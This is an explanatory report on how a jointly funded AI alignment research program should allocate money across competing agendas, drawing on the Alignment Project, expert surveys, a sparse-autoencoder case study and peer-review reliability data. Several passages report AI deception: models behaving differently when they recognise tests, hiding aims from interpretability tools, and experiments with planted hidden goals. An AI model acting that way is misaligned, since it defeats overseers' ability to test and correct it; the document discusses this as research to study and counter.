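# How a pooled international alignment research effort should choose among competing agendas

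## What would a pooled alignment effort have to choose between?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what the people responsible for them intend, even when the systems are more capable than those people. Developers already train their models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government research organization, expects today's training and control methods to fall short for future systems. It cites signs from small-scale experiments that advanced AI could work against the objectives its developers gave it.

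AI companies do a large part of alignment research. Universities, nonprofits and start-ups do much of the rest, with money from governments, foundations and the AI companies themselves. Some of these funders have begun to pool their money. A pooled effort is a research program that several states, companies or foundations fund jointly and run under one set of rules. Its managers see many more ideas than they can fund, and they have no test to show in advance which ones will work. When OpenAI joined such an effort, it wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable".

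### Agendas and proposals

An agenda is a line of alignment research with its own theory of what will go wrong and what would fix it. Several teams usually pursue the same one. One example is the "safe by design" agenda of RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit whose founders come from cryptography and other fields. RESI starts from the premise that benchmarks and deliberate attacks on a system can find failures but cannot establish that an important class of failures is absent. It proposes that researchers follow modern cryptography by first defining a safety property precisely, then building a mechanism whose guarantee they can analyze before anyone deploys the system. An impossibility result would also count as progress, because it may show that researchers have to restate the problem.

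A proposal is one team's request for resources, usually within one agenda. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, won a grant for a system called Scientist AI, described as "safe by design". According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, one part of the system tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can separate fact from opinion. Another part has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language, which should let people follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to lower the risk of deception or hidden aims.

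An agenda is workable if it could succeed given enough resources. A reviewer can learn a good deal about a proposal from the team's record and plan, but rather little about whether the agenda behind it is workable. LawZero, for example, might deliver everything it promised and its approach might still fail on a much more capable system, while a weak team might carry out a sound idea badly.

### Three decisions in one budget

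A pooled effort has to decide how much to give each agenda, which proposals to support within it, and when to change course. These decisions call for different knowledge, so a single ranking of proposals isn't enough to make all three.

Dividing money among agendas requires a view of the whole field: how likely each agenda is to be workable, whether another agenda already covers the same danger, and how much money its researchers could use well. Choosing between two teams that work on the same problem is a narrower job, and specialists in that problem can compare the methods, the people and the costs. Changing course depends on evidence that emerges after the program makes its awards, such as a failed experiment or a new kind of AI system that makes an old worry irrelevant.

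If a single ranking decides all the grants, each agenda's share depends on who applied. Suppose 200 teams apply under one agenda and 10 under another, and reviewers approve the same fraction of both groups. The popular agenda gets twenty times as many grants, although nobody decided that it deserved them.

### The Alignment Project

The closest existing case is the Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute. It opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. In its launch announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government also offered researchers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and start-ups the prospect of venture capital.

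By February 2026 the total had grown to £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute's website for the fund, *The Alignment Project*, lists sixteen backers, including the institute itself. Among them are the AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia, two British research funders, four companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic), and several foundations and investors. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) and said the money would not influence the selection. That assurance matters because AI companies have a stake in what alignment research finds. Not all the money is pooled. Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that the Canadian research institute CIFAR put its contribution into four Canadian projects, at up to $165,000 a year each.

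The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and made 60 awards to teams in eight countries, so about one application in thirteen succeeded. Shortlisting eliminated roughly seven in eight applications, while 59 percent of the shortlisted teams received awards.

That cut rested on a short form. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants had up to 500 words for the problem and their solution, 500 for deliverables and timeline, and 200 for the budget, and they could list five earlier pieces of work. The institute assessed these forms on five criteria:

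- relevance to the fund's research priorities
- feasibility within the time and budget
- innovation beyond incremental improvement
- actionability, meaning tangible outputs and a path to their use
- the ability of the team, with the resources it asked for, to deliver

The published timetable allowed one week for this, from the deadline on 10 September to the results on 17 September 2025.

Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to write a full application with help from a research sponsor, an expert assigned by the institute. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the applications. Each funder in the coalition could also score applications by its own criteria, so the fund had no single agreed standard.

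Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the full £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average was £450,000. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* gives an expected length of 6 to 24 months, with one year as the default.

The winners are hard to compare. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying, among other things, what an AI system should remember and deliberately forget, since "memory design" may offer ways to shape behavior that have no counterpart among people. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing an algorithm for training AI models whose behavior follows a known probability distribution, to find out whether more predictable training is also easier to steer. Few reviewers could judge both projects with authority.

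The institute made careful rules for only one of the three decisions, the choice among proposals. Its guidance sets no budget for each research area. Reviewers assess each proposal by itself, except that the relevance criterion gives credit for filling gaps in existing knowledge, which is the closest the guidance comes to judging the portfolio as a whole. The fund pays monthly in arrears against milestones, and the institute checks a final report against the agreed outcomes. These checks can catch a team that fails to do what it promised, but they were not designed to show when an agenda has stopped making sense and the fund should change course.

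A second round might have filled these gaps. The UK government said one would open in the summer of 2026 when it announced the awards in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute has since closed applications and written on the fund's website that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. The Alignment Project has therefore completed only one selection round, and it has almost no outcomes yet because most of its projects are due to run into 2027.

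### Larger sums and larger plans

The fund is bigger than some other joint efforts. The AI Safety Fund, for example, gave a little over $5 million to 11 grantees in the round described in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, has made a single grant more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's whole budget. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it granted $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit for rigorous alignment research. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was the UK institute's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, and $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs.

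Proposals for international programs go much further, and they differ in what they would pool. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research. Other plans would pool the building of AI itself. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) proposes a "CERN for AI" type of scheme in which mid-sized economies would share computing power. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively argues for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Its author thinks a monopoly could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment, but could also concentrate power and reduce innovation. The AI Futures Project's *AI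 2040* would pool knowledge. The United States, China and other countries would agree to make all AI research public and to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The published research would include alignment techniques, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In a program that also builds AI, alignment research would have to compete with that work for staff and computing power.

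### Is research the bottleneck?

Some people who want a treaty on AI think that all plans for pooled research have the wrong priority. They think the world lacks limits that companies must not cross and an authority able to enforce them. More research would supply neither, they argue, and an attractive joint laboratory could use up the political attention that a treaty needs. Events in 2026 lend this some support. In September the heads of several leading AI companies publicly agreed that development should slow down, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that competition, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump stood in the way. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, told Huamani and Chan that the necessary coordination was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

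The reply is that enforcement itself needs research. *Pacing the Frontier* holds that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately, and Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that regulation will carry less weight without scientifically valid ways to test models. This is a good argument for work on testing and verification, but a weaker one for alignment research proper, which aims to make systems behave well rather than to prove to a rival that one has stopped building them.

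A better argument for alignment research is that a slowdown in which nobody learns how to align more capable systems would only postpone the danger. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and so has a commercial stake in the matter, wants slower progress to give risk prevention time to keep up, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he adds that people must use the time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back. Research can improve the training and the inspection, but only conscience or politics can make developers hold a model back.

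So the objection works against anyone who offers a research fund as a substitute for regulation, but it does not show that the research is wasted. The value of the extra time from a slowdown depends on the research done in it, and if there is no slowdown, research is a large part of what can still be done. Research and regulation do compete when the same officials must use their limited influence on either a treaty or a laboratory, though for a fund of £27 million the conflict is probably slight.

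### Four ways of choosing

In panel review, several outside experts score each proposal, and the funder combines their scores into a ranking. The funder then funds proposals in rank order until the money runs out, at a cutoff called the funding line.

A partial lottery also begins with review, but the scores only set each proposal's chance of funding. A random draw then decides some or all of the awards.

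Under portfolio rules, a program judges its portfolio, the whole set of agendas it funds at one time, by what the set achieves. For instance, it might limit the share of funding that goes to any one agenda or reserve money for approaches that few experts favor.

A program manager is a technical expert on a fixed term who may choose, change and stop projects without following panel scores. ARPA-E, the US agency for advanced energy research, and ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, call this person a program director.

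A program can combine them, for example by using portfolio rules to divide the budget among agendas and having panels pick the proposals within each agenda.

### Why alignment is a hard case

Most experience with these methods comes from fields such as medicine, energy and basic science, where a funder can usually tell eventually whether a project succeeded. An alignment funder can count publications and test whether a method works on current models, but it needs to know whether the method will still work on systems more capable than the people overseeing them. The UK AI Security Institute warns that what works today may not work in the future. Even once such systems exist, success may be hard to recognize because, as RESI points out, tests cannot prove the absence of a whole class of failures. Reviewers therefore get little feedback on the quality of their judgment.

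A single agenda that solved alignment might also make the others unnecessary, whereas ten useful medical projects are worth more than one. The effort would then want to maximize the chance that at least one agenda succeeds. If one agenda has a 30 percent chance and another has an independent 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44 percent. If the less promising agenda could succeed only in circumstances where the other would succeed anyway, adding it leaves the chance at 30 percent. This is why OpenAI sees special value in "uncorrelated" outside research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working. But one success will not be enough if safety needs several lines of research together, and RESI describes its own work as a complement to evaluation, control and other research.

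Time may also be short. Resolution believes that superintelligence could arrive within a few years, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years. The Alignment Project took almost seven months to get from launch to its first awards, and its standard project lasts a year. If a program on that schedule waited for results before choosing again, each round would take about 19 months, and two rounds would take slightly more than three years. A single funder can decide much faster, as Coefficient Giving's six weeks show, but a coalition of sixteen probably could not.

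## How far do experts disagree about alignment agendas, and why?

Experts largely agree that AI systems need better testing and monitoring. They disagree much more about how to build trustworthy systems, which is what most alignment agendas try to do.

### Six agendas

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) catalogs the field's dozens of agendas and the organizations behind them. Six of the larger agendas show how much their starting assumptions differ.

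Interpretability researchers worry that a model could behave well in tests while pursuing a different goal. They want tools that read the model's internal computation directly, so that developers could find deception or a hidden goal. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the best-known teams.

Scalable oversight is research into how people can judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, on the theory that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Geoffrey Irving of Resolution helped invent debate while at OpenAI. In another method, iterated distillation and amplification, a person solves hard problems with the help of several copies of a model, and developers then train a new model to imitate the team.

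People who work on training for good values expect that careless training will give models the wrong aims, or good habits that fail in unfamiliar situations. They try to shape a model's character with human ratings, written principles and feedback from other models. AI companies do most of this work because they already train their products this way.

Supporters of formal guarantees, such as RESI, do not trust testing to rule out the worst failures and want mathematical analysis of a system's safety instead. LawZero is pursuing Scientist AI for a similar reason, and ARIA funded a large program on formal guarantees before changing course.

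Theorists of agents and learning think researchers do not yet understand goals or agency well enough to know what they are trying to align. These theorists study topics such as embedded agency, which is how an agent can reason about a world that includes it. They aim to produce concepts and theorems that other researchers could build on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, started much of this work, and small groups and academics continue it.

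Supporters of automated alignment research, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to do much of the alignment work because they fear that human researchers will be too slow once AI speeds up its own development. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) criticizes this approach.

### What the surveys found

Lists of research priorities tend not to show which ones matter most. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), for example, covers many areas but does not rank them. The most detailed attempt at a ranking is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. About half worked at universities, and most of the others in industry or at nonprofits.

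Respondents picked the fields they knew and rated research areas within them from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance rating measured how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability rating measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two average ratings. Of the 105 areas, 76 had enough ratings to include.

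| Agenda | Related area in the survey | Importance | Tractability | Raters | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 | 13 |
| Interpretability | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 | 60 |
| Scalable oversight | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 | 32 |
| Scalable oversight | Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 9 | 47 |
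| Good values | Pluralistic value alignment | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4 | 19 |
| Good values | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 3.10 | 2.80 | 10 | 69 |
| Formal guarantees | Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 | 45 |
| Formal guarantees | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 | 54 |
| Theory | Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 | 59 |

Testing and monitoring ranked highest, with six of the top ten areas concerning evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Automated alignment research is missing from the ranking because it was not one of the 105 areas included.

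Some of these averages come from split ratings. Twelve people rated the importance of verifiable architectures, with a mean of 3.92 and a variance of 2.63. Since every rating was a whole number from 1 to 5, these figures are possible only if seven or eight people gave it a 5, three or four gave it a 1 or 2, and nobody gave it a 3. The seven importance ratings for feature and circuit analysis, the detailed reverse engineering of a model's internals, were also split. Their mean was 3.43, but four or five people gave it a 4 or 5 and the other two or three gave it a 1 or 2. A funder who read either mean as lukewarm approval would misread it. By contrast, all eight people who rated the importance of applied interpretability gave it a 3 or higher.

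With so few raters, the exact ranks mean little. Raters also chose the fields they rated, and because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether raters favored their own work. The tractability question was about measurable progress within two years, which puts slow research at a disadvantage and may partly explain why theory did poorly.

Newer surveys cover broader questions. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 people who attended an invitation-only summit on existential risk in February 2026. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25 percent. Respondents could also name up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15 percent chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14, behind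 fields including advocacy and policy. One commenter objected that the organizers had selected people with similar views and then given them a reading list. If so, estimates probably vary more across the whole field.

Another 2026 survey, *What is the alignment community thinking*, comes from CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. It put the same statements to a panel of 14 researchers and to readers of online forums. Among the readers, 84 percent agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behavior from interpretability tools. The panel was split, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5 and a standard deviation of 2.6. Neither group is a fair sample of alignment researchers, as CaML acknowledges, and several panelists specialize in animal welfare.

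These surveys rate only existing work, so they may miss some of the best ideas. In 2024, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reported that most of the roughly 125 alignment researchers surveyed thought existing agendas did not cover the space of plausible approaches.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Much of the disagreement is about the future of AI, and only indirectly about the research. The survey of summit respondents defined artificial general intelligence as AI able to automate over 90 percent of 2025 jobs. Respondents' estimates of when there would be an even chance of it ranged from 2027 to 2045. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned toward spending more on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned toward spending less.

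How much time someone expects to have also affects how they should rank the agendas. Suppose a theory agenda needs eight years and then has a 40 percent chance of working, while an applied agenda needs two years and has a 15 percent chance. Someone who is sure of having two years, but sees only a 30 percent chance of having eight, should put the theory agenda's overall chance at 12 percent (0.3 × 0.4) and prefer the applied one. If the chance of having eight years is 60 percent, the theory agenda's overall chance rises to 24 percent, which makes it the better choice. Shorter timelines therefore strengthen the case for value training and interpretability tools that already work over theory and formal guarantees. This ranking could change if AI systems can do eight years of theory in one.

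Researchers also disagree about whether results on today's models will carry over to stronger ones. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares alignment techniques by how they could fail, and finds that all but one could fail because good behavior learned in training does not generalize. People who expect it to generalize have good reason to favor value training and experiments on current models, while those who don't will rank formal guarantees and theory higher.

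The same evidence can support both sides. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, discusses Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior in the standard tests fell to zero, but largely because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers suppressed that recognition by altering the model's internal state, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Google DeepMind considers this a success for applied interpretability. A skeptic could answer that tests which worked on weaker models had failed on a stronger one, and that the fix may not last either.

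The ranking of agendas also depends on whether failure would be gradual or sudden. If models first go wrong in small, visible ways, developers can correct their training as they go, and value training looks good. If a model conceals its aims until it can act on them, developers need a method that works before the first serious failure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* warns that an early and strong tendency toward deception could defeat every technique it reviews except debate and Scientist AI. Anyone who expects such deception should therefore rank those two higher and automated alignment research lower, since the AIs doing the research might be deceptive. They could rank interpretability higher or lower, because fear of concealment is the best reason to look inside a model, but most of CaML's forum readers think a deceptive model could hide from the tools.

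Finally, experts mean different things by success. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) argues that a measure can promote alignment in one sense and be counterproductive in another, because researchers fear different dangers and hold different values. For example, a model that always follows its developer's orders is less likely to escape control, but it would also be more useful to a developer who wanted to seize power. At the summit, 43 of 59 respondents wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power. Someone with that priority would favor training a model to refuse certain orders, which conflicts with defining alignment strictly as doing what the people responsible intend.

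Scientist AI and iterated distillation and amplification have the fewest ways to fail in the comparison above, but they also have a high "safety tax", the performance or money a developer gives up to use a safer method. Their rank therefore depends on whether a method that companies may refuse to adopt counts as a solution. The most sceptical position is that of *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which argues that alignment research could not succeed and would not be enough if it did. That would put every agenda below other uses of the money.

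### The case of sparse autoencoders

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its priorities after testing sparse autoencoders, a tool it had worked on for much of the previous year. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to make a language model's internal state readable. That state is a long list of numbers at each step, and the autoencoder rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry would match a concept people could name.

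Nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to check the dictionary against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a practical task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful (*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, 2025). They compared two kinds of classifier on Gemma 2, an open Google model. A linear probe used labeled examples to find a direction in the raw numbers that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The other classifier could use only a few dictionary entries.

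The team trained both on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including some with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). They expected the dictionary to do better on the new prompts because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

The results were the opposite. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A classifier using a single dictionary entry could not fit the training data. One using about twenty entries fitted the data and handled similar prompts well, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

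The autoencoders did help in one respect, by revealing that only the harmless training examples contained questions, an accidental clue that the team then removed. Removing it probably improved the linear probe as well, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

Smith and colleagues did not think this test alone justified a change of direction. They also relied on other disappointing results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), for example, found that simple methods could match the autoencoders at spotting accidental patterns and poor data. The two studies were not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. The DeepMind team concluded that the field had probably invested too much in the method. It kept the autoencoders as a tool for exploration and said it might return to researching them if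 a particularly important and tractable direction emerged or if there was significant progress on the method's core problems.

Sam Marks of Anthropic objected to the inference, arguing that even a perfect dictionary might not give a classifier any advantage on new prompts. Marks therefore thought the test showed a limit of interpretability in general more than a fault in autoencoders. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision rested on several failed applications, technical defects and a shortage of convincing successes. Marks accepted much of this evidence, and agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's computation should change their minds. The objection is fair as far as the single test goes, but if Marks is right, the result also counts against interpretability tools other than autoencoders.

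Later work has strengthened the case against the autoencoders of that time. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, although they accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. The DeepMind team had already expressed regret that it judged its progress in 2024 largely by how well the autoencoders reconstructed the original numbers, and it now thinks practical tasks would have taught it more. The result supports that view, although real models may differ from the artificial data.

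By December 2025 the team had moved away from complete reverse engineering altogether, though it still called this "one bet among several". Anthropic kept developing the autoencoders, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a new variant. Its researchers have also tried a method that describes a model's internal state in ordinary language, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Marks is a coauthor, so two people who had read the earlier evidence differently worked on the same alternative.

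The larger disagreement, about whether to continue this research, remains. The blogger agarriga argues in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that fully understanding a model requires finding its concepts, and that researchers should keep trying to get the method right. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that anyone can plan the most important breakthroughs in advance, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the next two to five. Someone without that deadline could accept all the team's test results and still fund the research it moved away from.

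### What research could settle

Researchers can settle fairly soon whether a method beats simpler ones on a measurable task, and they can do the same for some claims about automated research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and compares automated researchers with 28 people experienced in AI safety. It leaves open whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and whether stronger human researchers would do better. A funder could pay for experiments on both questions now, but they would reveal much less about open-ended research, where nobody can reliably grade the answers.

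Evidence on whether methods carry over to stronger models will come more slowly. Researchers can test each method on every new generation of models and drop those that stop working. A method that keeps working for several generations deserves more confidence, but it could still fail on the first system that its overseers cannot understand.

Experiments on deception have a similar limit. Researchers have trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. Failure shows that the colleagues' tools are inadequate, but success shows only that they can find a planted deception, which may be easier to find than one a model developed by itself.

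Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive will eventually prove right or wrong, but too late to help set the budget. What counts as success is partly a question of values, so no experiment can answer it. States and companies that pool their money will have to agree on an answer or knowingly fund agendas with different aims.

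## How well does peer review predict which research pays off?

Whatever method a pooled effort uses to choose among agendas, it will probably ask outside experts to score proposals at some stage. Those experts may disagree so much that whether a proposal is funded depends on who happens to read it, or they may agree and still be wrong about how the work will turn out.

Low reliability limits how well review scores can predict anything. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the proposals. If it is 0.5, the correlation between the scores and any later result cannot exceed the square root of 0.5, or about 0.7, where 1 would be perfect prediction. High reliability doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, however, because a panel of like-minded experts can all make the same mistake.

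### Do reviewers agree?

In 2009, 45 panels at Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council scored 2,705 proposals, and the council funded 620 of them. Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, simulated slightly different panels by drawing at random from the scores each proposal had received, so that some panel members counted more than once and others not at all. They then ranked the proposals again. Nine percent of all proposals were funded in every simulation, and 61 percent were never funded. The results of the other 788 depended to some degree on the panel. These included 365 of the proposals the council had funded, or 59 percent, and 423 it had rejected.

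The 59 percent includes proposals that fell below the funding line in only a few simulations, so it overstates how many awards were close to a coin toss. But the simulations also understate the role of chance, because they reshuffle the scores of reviewers who sat in the same room and heard the same discussion. Graves and colleagues expected two separate panels to differ more.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, covers 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single reviewer's score ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging several reviewers' scores raises reliability because their individual quirks partly cancel out. If one score has reliability r, the average of k independent scores has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.25, four reviewers give 0.57 and nine give 0.75, a common threshold for good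 reliability. The Norwegian funders used three to five reviewers on average, and their averaged scores had a reliability between 0.50 and 0.65.

Hesselberg and colleagues also looked for causes of reviewers' disagreement and found that consistent harshness or leniency explained only about 3 percent of the variation in it, so a funder cannot fix much by adjusting for those habits. Reviewers picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed more than ordinary panel members, by about 15 percent of the average disagreement, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

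*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes a test of peer review in machine learning, the field closest to alignment. The organizers of the 2014 NeurIPS conference sent 170 of its 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. According to *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024), the results imply that if a second committee chose again, between 38 and 64 percent of the accepted papers would be the same, compared with 25 percent if committees chose at random. These reviewers were judging finished papers with results. Judging proposals should be harder, because nobody has done the work yet.

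The most pessimistic result comes from *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), in which 43 reviewers assessed the same 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The study found no agreement on quality, and the outcome appeared to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. However, the NIH had eventually funded all the applications, some at once and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Reviewers therefore had to separate excellent proposals from good ones, with no bad ones in the set. This can't fully explain the low agreement, because agreement was also low in a larger experiment with 412 scientists and 48 NIH proposals, half of them unfunded.

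Reviewers agree more about weak proposals than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application 81 to 82 percent of the time for poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent for the top ones. Chance explains part of this gap. When few applications get top scores, even two reviewers who scored at random would agree more often on rejections than on awards.

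Discussion makes a panel look more reliable than it is. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement before and after reviewers met, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. Members had persuaded one another, and each panel had settled on its own view. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites a similar experiment in which two panels scored the same 65 proposals. The two panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores.

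Adding independent reviewers would probably help more than lengthening meetings. Graves and colleagues estimated that enlarging panels to 11 members would cost about A$18,500, or 3 percent of an average grant, for each additional proposal decided with confidence.

### Do the scores predict results?

The best evidence for panels comes from two economists who linked 137,215 NIH project grants, awarded from 1980 to 2008, to later papers, citations and patents. The NIH gives each application a percentile score, with lower scores being better. According to the summary in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 19 percent fewer high-impact papers and 14 percent fewer patents.

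Those figures account for the applicants' track records. Without that adjustment, the difference in citations was about 20 percent. It fell to 15 percent when the economists compared researchers with similar publications, and further adjustments for experience, earlier grants and institution changed it very little. The reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from the applicants' résumés.

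In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) used the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percent, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, the score explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations. Grants in the top two percentiles did better than the rest, but from the third percentile on, grants with neighboring scores did about equally well. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17 percent produced no citations.

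Fang and colleagues also reported an area under the curve of 0.54. This means that if one grant were picked at random from those cited more than the median and one from those cited less, the panels would have given the more-cited grant the better score 54% of the time, counting ties as half. Perfect prediction would give an area of 1, and a coin toss 0.5.

Lauer and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, found a slightly lower figure still for heart research. They examined 6,873 grants from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the NIH, and counted articles among the 10 percent most cited for their topic, type and year. The area under the curve was 0.52. Better-scored grants produced somewhat more of these articles, but they also had larger budgets, and there was no association between a grant's score and the number of these articles per million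 dollars.

The optimists and pessimists hardly disagree about the facts. The average grant in the economists' sample led to 291 citations, so the 15 percent difference associated with a typical difference in score is about 44 citations. That is about a thirteenth of the standard deviation, which was 574 because a few grants produced thousands of citations and many produced almost none. Squaring that fraction gives the share of the variation in citations that scores explain, about 0.6 percent, which is close to the 1 percent that Fang and colleagues found.

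This weak signal is more useful to funders that make many choices. Over thousands of awards, 15 percent more citations is a substantial gain. A program choosing 60 projects would have trouble distinguishing that gain from luck, and one dividing its money among six agendas would have almost no chance of detecting it.

### The missing results of rejected proposals

All three analyses compare scores with results only for funded grants, because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have achieved. This limitation, known as range restriction, can make a useful score look useless.

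Suppose a panel scores ten proposals and funds the top three, and that we could see how valuable the results of all ten would have been.

| Panel's score | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of results | 8 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Across all ten proposals, the correlation between score and value is 0.93, and the panel picked the three best. But among those three, the top-scored project did worst and the correlation is −0.5, so an evaluator who sees only them might conclude that the panel couldn't judge proposals.

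*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) describes a test that the psychologist Robert Thorndike developed for applicants to pilot training. Its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with success in the course, but only 0.18 among the 13 percent of applicants with the best scores. The NIH is about as selective. It funded 17.4 percent of the 39,337 applications that Lindner and Nakamura studied, and 97 percent of the awards went to applications with scores in the best 30 percent.

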